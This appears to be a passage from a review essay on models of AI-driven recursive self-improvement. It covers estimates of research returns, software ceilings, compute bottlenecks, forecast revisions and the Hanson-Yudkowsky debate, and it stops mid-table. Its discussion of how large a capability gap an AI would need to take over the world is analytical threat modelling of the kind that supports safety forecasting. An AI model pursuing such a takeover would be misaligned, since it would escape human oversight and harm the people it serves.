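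There is more data on the returns to research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson, examined whether software has improved faster than research effort has grown. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14). The cost of running a language model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, though falling hardware costs and profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubled every six months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort grew, which would put *r* above 1.

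Other kinds of software give less reason for confidence. The same paper cites a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in efficiency over several decades.

Davidson and Houlden reached their own median through a chain of corrections to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
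| More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which counts for about as much again | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines with fresh, easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The chain begins with image recognition, reaches values as high as 4, and ends just above the threshold of 1. A different judgement at almost any step would move the final value across that threshold. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the chain ends at about 0.6 and progress slows from the first day.

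The paper's range for *r* allows for this, and gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all. But every correction after the first line is still a rough estimate, and nobody has observed software research without human researchers.

### The ceiling on software

The evidence is weakest for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and becoming an expert. If training the AI that takes over research requires 10^28 operations, people learn about 10,000 times more efficiently. Allowing for errors in both numbers, matching human learning would improve the AI's efficiency by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

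The paper then asks how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and multiplies seven guesses:

- A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules that work for language models it is badly undertrained, and correcting this would save a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- An AI could study only material relevant to its job (3 to 10 times).
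- The material could be much better than a human education (3 to 300 times).
- An AI does not have the brain's slow signals and purely local learning (3 to 100 times).
- A single AI could combine the advantages that different people are born with (3 to 10 times).
- Its learning algorithm could be better than the one evolution found (3 to 30 times).
- Copies could share their internal states directly instead of talking (3 to 10 times).

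The low ends multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10, which lowers the upper estimate by a factor of 10,000. Adding the distance to human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Measured gains are much smaller. The largest the paper found for a fixed level of performance was a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. Even the lowest ceiling in the range requires an improvement 10,000 times as large. That could still be possible, because several of the listed advantages are real and nobody has yet had 900 times the research labour to pursue them. But there is no data for choosing between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

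Repeating the median run with different ceilings shows how much depends on the choice:

| Assumed distance to the ceiling | Progress in the first year | Progress by the time AI improves more slowly than people did | Rise in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years of progress | 3.4 years | 4 years | about 10,000 times |
| 11 years | 4.4 years | 6 years | about a million times |
| 16 years | 5.2 years | 8 years | about 100 million times |

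The ceiling has a modest effect on the first year but a very large one on the final gap, and it matters even more when returns are high. With *r* at 3.6 and the ceiling at 11 years, the AI makes nearly all 11 years of progress in under four months, so the final gap is the ceiling the modellers entered. The ceiling hardly matters with *r* at 0.4, because the AI makes less than a year of progress in its first year.

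One of the paper's variations supports the same conclusion. It lets AI take over research gradually and starts from today's less advanced software, which raises the median *r* to 1.7 and moves the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten or more years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

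### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden treat an increase in AI skill as an increase in the number of AIs at the same skill level. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead represents skill directly as research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. In this model, an AI company first automates its coding, which lets it set up experiments faster. The computing power available to run them then limits progress, so further gains in coding matter less and less. The company can still learn more from each experiment if its AI's research taste improves, and this produces the model's fastest intelligence explosions.

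As AI improves, its better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but each further improvement in AI also takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating through taste alone only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this growing difficulty, so that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. This happened in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. With the median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not sustain an explosion.

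The figure of 20% comes from a formula of the same form as Forethought's:

ratio of successive doubling times = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If the two numbers in the exponent were equal, every doubling would take the same time. Changing either one by about a quarter would be enough to make the median case accelerate.

The model also includes growth in the company's computing power, which Davidson and Houlden left out, so AI can reach superintelligence even where taste alone would not be enough. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, superintelligence arrives within a year of the automation of coding in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland used his judgement to raise these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design and manufacturing.

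The simulations estimate only when AI crosses the project's threshold for superintelligence and how likely it is to cross it quickly, so none of these results measures the final gap.

To model an AI that does research faster than humans, the forecasters need to estimate the value of superhuman taste in choosing experiments. They start by comparing human researchers. In their recent estimates, a company learns about 4 times as much from an experiment picked by its best researcher as from one picked by its median researcher. They then assume that AI's taste rises by a steady number of standard deviations as effective compute grows. For successive doublings to keep the same ratio, as in the formula above, each standard deviation must also multiply the value of an experiment by the same amount.

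If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, and their experiments are worth four times the median researcher's, then each standard deviation multiplies the value of experiments by about 1.6. The project's superintelligent AI researcher is nine standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the best human, so its experiments are worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the median researcher's and 16 times the best researcher's.

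The ratio comes from researchers between the median and the best, and the factor of 16 assumes that the same pattern continues for another six standard deviations. It may not, because a researcher can do no better than choose the most informative experiment available. If a perfect choice were worth only ten times the median researcher's, AI would exhaust the gains about two standard deviations above the best human. But AI might also have a wider view of what is possible and find experiments that no person would think of. We cannot determine which is the case from data on human researchers.

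### From *AI 2027* to the forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a great deal as it revised its models. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only 17% of the simulations in the December 2025 model are at least that fast. The project attributes most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, based on how fast AI had passed through the human range on various tests.

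The project also found mistakes in the earlier model's account of the years before full automation. That model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, as though ideas never became harder to find. It also put no limit on computing power for experiments, and a programming error exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. These corrections and other changes moved the forecast for AI that could replace the company's programmers from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. The changes to the model had more effect than the new data.

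New data then moved the forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to four and a half months for the length of coding task that AI could complete, instead of the five and a half months the forecasters had assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused a larger change in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from the report that AI had sped up overall progress at the company to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had put the chance of such a large speedup by that date at less than 4%. All of the forecasters now expect AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments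 deliberately slow down. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

METR's finding is strong evidence that the loop has started sooner than the model's makers expected. It is much weaker evidence of how far the loop will run, because people still take part in the research and the AI has not yet passed the best of them. The finding is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and Lorica notes that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

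The forecast depends heavily on how well those tasks represent research as a whole. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the November model that splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The second is judging whether a better score on a test means a more useful AI, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI dominates the top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is also an assumption, but a plausible one for work that can't be checked quickly.

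Benchmarks also suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than it does in ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, according to data from OpenAI and Google, with the lengths that popular forecasts imply. A projection from benchmark scores is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The length implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times longer than either company's figure. These differences do not contradict METR, because a company can still speed up its research with AI that handles only short tasks. But they are evidence against inferring the date of full automation directly from a benchmark.

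### Limited computing power for experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments, which need chips. An AI company with 900 times the researchers and the same chips can give each researcher only a 900th as much computing power. Many new ideas for training AI work at a small scale but fail at a large one, so researchers cannot always replace a large experiment by thinking harder.

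Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect such limits to take hold early. According to Forethought, they doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. At Greenblatt's rate, that tenfold gain is worth about 1.2 standard deviations. AI that began level with the best experts would become clearly better than any of them, but would remain far short of six standard deviations above the human range. The median Forethought run makes the same tenfold gain in less than three months and then continues for several more orders of magnitude.

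Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a similar view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). An explosion on that scale would have to continue for many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. He gives such an explosion a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel reports that both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

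The objection is to Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labour and computing power have an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If the elasticity were below 1, the stock of chips would cap the speed of research. Progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find, and the feedback loop would stop long before software reached any limit of its own.

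Those who expect an explosion have several replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time, as Forethought's earlier paper points out. The most informative experiments are often about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have never been able to run many of these, because the runs have grown as fast as the supply of chips, yet software has kept improving. A company with almost unlimited research labour could also turn to problems that need more thought and less computation.

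Another reply is a thought experiment, which Forethought credits to Greenblatt and Lifland. In it, a leading AI company has always had the same chips but 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Most people would expect the company to have made far less progress. If cutting research labour that much would slow progress so greatly, the argument goes, increasing it by the same factor should speed progress up a great deal.

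The thought experiment shows that computing power alone does not produce progress, which is enough to refute anyone who believes that labour hardly matters. It does not show what extra labour would achieve. The next table sets aside duplicated work and starts from a company where labour and computing power matter equally:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour cut to a 900th | Labour raised 900-fold |
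|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times slower | 30 times faster |
| 0.5 | 450 times slower | 2 times faster |

The company in the bottom row suffers far more from losing researchers than the company in the top row does, but it gains almost nothing from adding more. A strong intuition that the slower, smaller company would fail therefore fits the sceptics' view at least as well as the opposite view.

*AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the computing power, and they expected it to be 40% slower. The square-root rule predicts 68%, so their answer suggests that computing power matters less than Davidson and Houlden assume. But the question was about a tenfold change, and the explosion requires a 900-fold change followed by many more doublings. The same answer also fits a research process in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing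 power is 0.5, and unlimited labour could never speed progress up by more than about 13 times. A company with that research process would get a first jump larger than Forethought's median of 8, and then its progress would slow.

Data from Anthropic can rule out only the most pessimistic case, the bottom row of the table, because the two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms that Cotra infers from METR's report already exceeds that row's maximum of 2. A maximum of 13 is still well above anything METR measured, so both sides would expect no visible bottleneck so far. Evidence can distinguish the two views only once AI labour has grown much faster than the supply of chips for long enough to show whether research speeds up with it.

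## Whether the equations describe smarter AI or more AI

Davidson and Houlden's model always counts better software as extra copies of the same AI. It therefore treats a company with a million competent AI researchers as identical to one with a few brilliant ones, provided both get the same amount of research done. But the capability gap between AI and humans would be very different at the two companies, because extra copies get more research done but are no more skilled.

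### Research counted in interchangeable units

Most growth-style models of an intelligence explosion treat research as a single quantity, so a researcher who gets half as much done counts as half a researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) shows the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a first-year computer science student is worth a thousandth of Radford, the models imply that a thousand students are as good as he is and 2,000 are better. Whatever the ratio, some number of students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

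The models allow for duplicated work, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. But they put no limit on the researchers' combined output, so enough researchers can always match a smaller number of smarter ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how far researchers can work in parallel.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate two ways better software could expand an AI workforce. If running an AI takes less computing power, a company can run proportionally more copies. If training one takes less, the company can train a more capable AI on the same chips, and a modeller then has to decide how many of the old AIs each new one is worth. They assume that ten times the training efficiency is worth ten times the researchers, but call this assumption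 potentially questionable. The assumption understates the value of greater capability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

Their own projection shows how much is at stake. It uses estimates averaged over three subfields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nine doublings make the software 512 times better. Chan and colleagues also estimate that one company's present chips could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers (plausible range 2 million to 200 million). The same equation then fits either of these outcomes:

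- If all the gains reduce running costs, the company ends up with about 10 billion researchers who are no smarter than before.
- If all the gains go into training, it still has 20 million researchers. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, each is about 3 standard deviations more capable.

The available data don't match the equations well either. Estimates of the returns to software research are based on training efficiency, but the number of copies depends on how much compute each copy takes to run, and nobody knows whether research improves training and running efficiency at the same rate.

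In the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), explosive improvement in algorithms implies explosive growth in the number of AIs. To conclude that intelligence explodes too, one has to assume that it rises without limit as effective training compute grows, as Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote.

### An exchange rate between quality and quantity

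A model can also put a price on quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this rule:

effective researchers = computing power for running AI × capability^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and takes a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier research. With those values, one more point on the index is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one.

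This range is very wide, and the estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI. The rule also has the same problem as the student example. If 120 copies of the older model are equivalent to one copy of the newer model, the rule treats them as equivalent on every research problem, including those the older model could never solve.

The feedback in this model comes from smarter AI, rather than from more copies as in the other models. Better algorithms raise capability, while the computing power for running AI stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the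 fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising. Their calculation predates METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

### Ord's labour explosion

Ord locates the confusion between more AI and smarter AI in a single substitution. The usual starting point is an equation from growth economics:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the research labour and δ (delta) the productivity of each researcher. As in Davidson and Houlden's equations, λ below 1 represents duplicated work and β above 0 represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Modellers then let AI do the research by setting labour equal to computing power (*C*) times efficiency:

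*L* = *C* × *A*

The equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on *A* is above 1 and *A* reaches infinity by a fixed date, even though *C* never changes.

The substitution works only if *A* means computational efficiency, because multiplying computing power by efficiency gives an amount of labour, which multiplying it by intelligence would not. Labour is therefore the quantity that goes to infinity. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, and there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

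Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, and the best course presumably includes both more copies and more intelligence. This is a reasonable lower bound on the pace of progress but not on the AI's intelligence, because a company could use all of its gains to run extra copies.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

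In the standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this depends on the choice to write growth as a power of *A*. More generally, let d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* is any function that stays positive. Each small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the present level of *A* to infinity

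*A* reaches infinity by a fixed date only if this integral is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. The function *A* log *A* doesn't meet this condition, although it makes *A* grow much faster than exponentially. The table starts each process at 10.

| *f*(*A*) | After 1 unit of time | After 2 | After 3 | Reaches infinity by a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 27 | 74 | 200 | No |
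| *A* log *A* | 520 | 24 million | 10^20 | No |
| *A*² | already infinite | – | – | Yes, after 0.1 units |

The middle row could describe AI research if each researcher benefited slightly from having others around, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Even a little duplicated work or difficulty in finding new ideas could cancel this effect, so this kind of growth is a narrow special case in continuous equations.

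It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time it takes to go around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the *generation time*. An AI company has to design, train and test each new AI before that AI can help with the next. If this always takes at least three months, the company completes at most 40 generations in ten years. Each generation makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement over those ten years is also finite, however large each one is.

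For *A* to reach infinity, the company would have to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. If the first took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, all of them would be over within four years. If they instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and *A* would never become infinite. The size of the improvements matters much less, because *A* can reach infinity even if each generation adds a little less than the one before, as long as generation times shrink fast enough.

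Training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Ord expects every such loop to reach a minimum length eventually. In that case, growth would speed up while AI took over the research and the loop shortened, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

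An infinite value in one of these models is therefore weak evidence for an unlimited gap between AI and people. Most modellers don't take the infinity literally, and some measures can become infinite without a remarkable change in ability. If an AI's error rate falls from one in 100 tasks to zero, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. METR's *time horizon* behaves similarly. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but another AI could still be far more capable.

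A finite gap can still be enormous. If each of forty generations doubled efficiency, the total gain would be about a trillionfold. Ord also warns that AI could be dangerous without any explosive growth, because research running steadily at ten times its earlier speed would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli replaces the single pool of research with many separate tasks, such as writing code or interpreting a result. People can do all of these tasks, but AI can do only a share α of them. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. More copies of a weak AI can no longer replace Radford, because there are necessary tasks that none of the copies can do.

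In this model, AI can improve through *capability progress*, which increases the share of tasks it can do, and *efficiency progress*, which increases how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) lists similar factors for research in any field, from cancer drugs to software: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

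As the level of AI technology *A* rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as *A*^(−μ), and efficiency grows as *A*^η. With computing power and human staff fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both of these:

- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the most research that could get done with unlimited AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

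If efficiency improves quickly and capability slowly, AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks AI can do, but the project can go no faster than people finish the rest. If capability improves quickly and efficiency slowly, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. For example, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 9,000 more can never do more research than 10,000 people would, even if AI can do nearly everything.

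AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

The model still has the problem of treating researchers as interchangeable, but only within each task. It treats an AI that does a task outstandingly well the same as a cheaper AI that does it adequately, and it counts any improvement in quality on a task AI can already do as efficiency. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for AI research as a whole. It is more plausible for fixing bugs than for choosing which idea to pursue.

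### The ceiling set by human tasks

Even with unlimited computing power, the tasks that only people can do limit the company's total research capacity. If *L* is the capacity of the human staff alone, the ceiling is:

*L* × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times what the staff could do alone. A factor of 2 comes from people moving to the half that AI cannot do, and the remaining factor of about 3 comes from plentiful work on the automated tasks partly making up for scarce work on the others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times.

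The next table applies the same model to limited amounts of AI labour. It gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 360 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 92,000 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, an AI workforce a million times the size of the human staff achieves hardly more than one a thousand times its size. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves nothing if AI labour is only ten times the human staff. The largest gains come when the share of tasks and the amount of AI labour rise together, and automating the last few per cent of tasks matters far more than automating the first half.

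The figures depend heavily on σ, which no one has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation in the wider economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling at 90% of tasks runs from 10 to about 760,000 times the human level. The ceiling applies to how much research gets done, so the AI behind a 370-fold increase might be no better than a competent person at any single task.

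### Estimates from recent progress

Tadepalli estimates both returns by comparing the growth of AI with the growth of research staff. At leading companies, research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer. The calculation then takes four steps:

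1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth, and more computing power for training accounts for the rest.
3. In the METR tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, long tasks thin out at a steady rate. Each doubling of the horizon therefore lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
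4. Together, these figures imply that better software alone cuts the human share of research by about two-thirds a year. Given the growth in staff and a σ of 0.61, a cut of 28% would be enough.

The capability returns come to 3.45. Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli also drew them at random 200,000 times.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
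| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The median capability returns across the draws are only 2.01, mostly because the ranges for σ and task lengths extend further below the baseline values than above them.

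The efficiency estimate is very close to the threshold, and which side it falls on depends on how its sources are weighted. The fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance gets half the weight, and three measures of training efficiency share the other half. Using prices alone would give returns of about 1.4. Weighting all four sources equally would give about 0.9, in which case progress would eventually slow. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model would.

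The capability estimate is further from the threshold but is based on little data. Only 15 of the timed tasks take people longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. If real research contains more long tasks than this sample suggests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over a smaller share of the remaining work. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit lowers that share from 60% to 30% and the capability returns to about 1.4, which would still be above both the threshold and the efficiency returns. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which holds in 80% of the draws, is therefore stronger than either estimate alone.

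More generally, Ord's analysis implies that returns measured over a few years cannot settle whether growth blows up, because that depends on the returns at every level of technology that AI has yet to reach. Returns above 1 are still some evidence for an explosion.

### The kinds of gap these models support

The equation that Ord criticises can support a claim about quantity, such as that AI will do the work of billions of researchers, but a claim that AI will be smarter than any human researcher needs a separate argument. Tadepalli's model describes a gap in research output between a company with AI and the same company without it. The gap comes from AI that can do a growing share of what people do. The model includes superhuman research taste only as a cheaper way to do an existing task, and it can't represent research done without people. An explosion in this model would therefore not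 imply AI six standard deviations above the best researchers. The AI Futures Model does represent such skill, but it extrapolates the value of that skill from differences among human researchers.

Limited computing power for training could also lead to more AI without smarter AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising algorithm quality further to a million adds nothing. A company in this position could still find cheaper ways to run its AI, which would let it run more and more copies even though the AI had stopped getting smarter.

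Some evidence supports a weaker version of this. One of the studies behind Tadepalli's efficiency estimate accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6 came from improvements that work equally well at any scale. The rest relied on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that companies looked for methods that suit large runs because their runs were growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found other methods.

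Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, since all of its chips run AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu include it as a separate input, but their estimates of how well labour can replace it conflict. If all research computing counts, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so extra AI researchers could readily make up for scarce chips. If only experiments at the scale of the largest models count, the estimate is about zero, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without more chips.

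Even if AI becomes much smarter, it may do so only in some fields. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow ability from the broad abilities that most of the economy uses. Broad abilities could lag for lack of data in fields where computers cannot check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would put AI far ahead of people in algorithm design and much of mathematics, but much less far ahead in most other work.

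## What gaps in ability between species, people and countries have produced

People usually infer how a capability gap of a given size would affect power or income from cases in which one group was more able than another, most often the case of our own species. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and only humans have since landed on the Moon.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

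From 2008 to 2013, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about what that case implies for AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a live debate. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve its own software until it was far more capable than anything else in the world, within weeks or even hours. Hanson agreed that AI could make the world economy grow very fast, but expected many projects and owners to share the gains.

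Hanson also estimated the gap that Yudkowsky's scenario would need, measuring capacity by something like economic product. Since the world has on the order of 10 billion people, an AI able to take it over would need about 10 billion times the capacity of one person. By this measure, Greenblatt's 4 billion AI workers would come close, even if none were smarter than a human.

Yudkowsky takes the human brain as evidence that modest changes in a mind can have vast effects. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. He thinks better algorithms explain most of the difference in ability, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so a scaled-up ape brain would have taken much less time to evolve.

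Yudkowsky's argument about returns starts from a mutation that lets a brain do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would keep the saving and have smaller brains. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Later improvements also did not take evolution ten times as long as earlier ones. He infers that intelligence did not run into steep diminishing returns between apes and people, and he sees no reason for them to begin just above the human level. He admits that this gives no figure for what a further fourfold increase would bring.

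Hanson explains the same history by culture, the skills and knowledge that people learn from one another. Culture does little for a species until the species can store and pass on enough of it. Humans crossed that threshold first, helped by language, free hands and wide ranges. Hanson thinks no large change in brain design is needed to explain what followed. The population that humans could support did not jump at once, but it began to grow faster. The same happened with farming and with industry. Hanson attributes all three accelerations mainly to better ways of spreading innovations.

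Latecomers fared differently in the three transitions. Chimpanzees gained nothing from what humans had learned because they could not copy it, but people who took up farming or industry late still made large gains. Hanson expects this trend to continue with AI, because knowledge now leaks easily between competitors.

Hanson cites the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools meant to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users.

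Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work. If something that accounts for 5% of a team's performance becomes 50% better, the team gains 2.5%, which is probably too little to produce the next improvement. If the same improvement is made to something that accounts for half of the team's performance, the team gains 25%. A better way to edit text is near the low end of that range, far below a better way to think.

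Much therefore depends on whether one project's discoveries reach the others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate, finds that Hanson was right that discoveries would spread. AI developers have converged on one basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps nearly everyone. Hanson was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but progress since 2012 has relied on ever more computing power. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulated brains, and that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising, would not lead to intelligent machines.

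The review predates METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so it could not test the feedback loop at the centre of the debate. Its findings on shared discoveries also concern the gap between AI projects rather than between AI and people. At the end of the live debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that even if AIs shared every improvement, people would be left behind because nobody can upgrade a biological brain in the same way. Reading about an AI's discoveries does not give people its way of thinking.

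### Toddlers, chimpanzees and monkeys

If humans are simply more intelligent than other apes, young children should do better at every kind of mental task, but if the human advantage lies in learning from others, it should appear first in social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

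All of them attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a hidden reward, compare quantities or reach food with a stick. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or work out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
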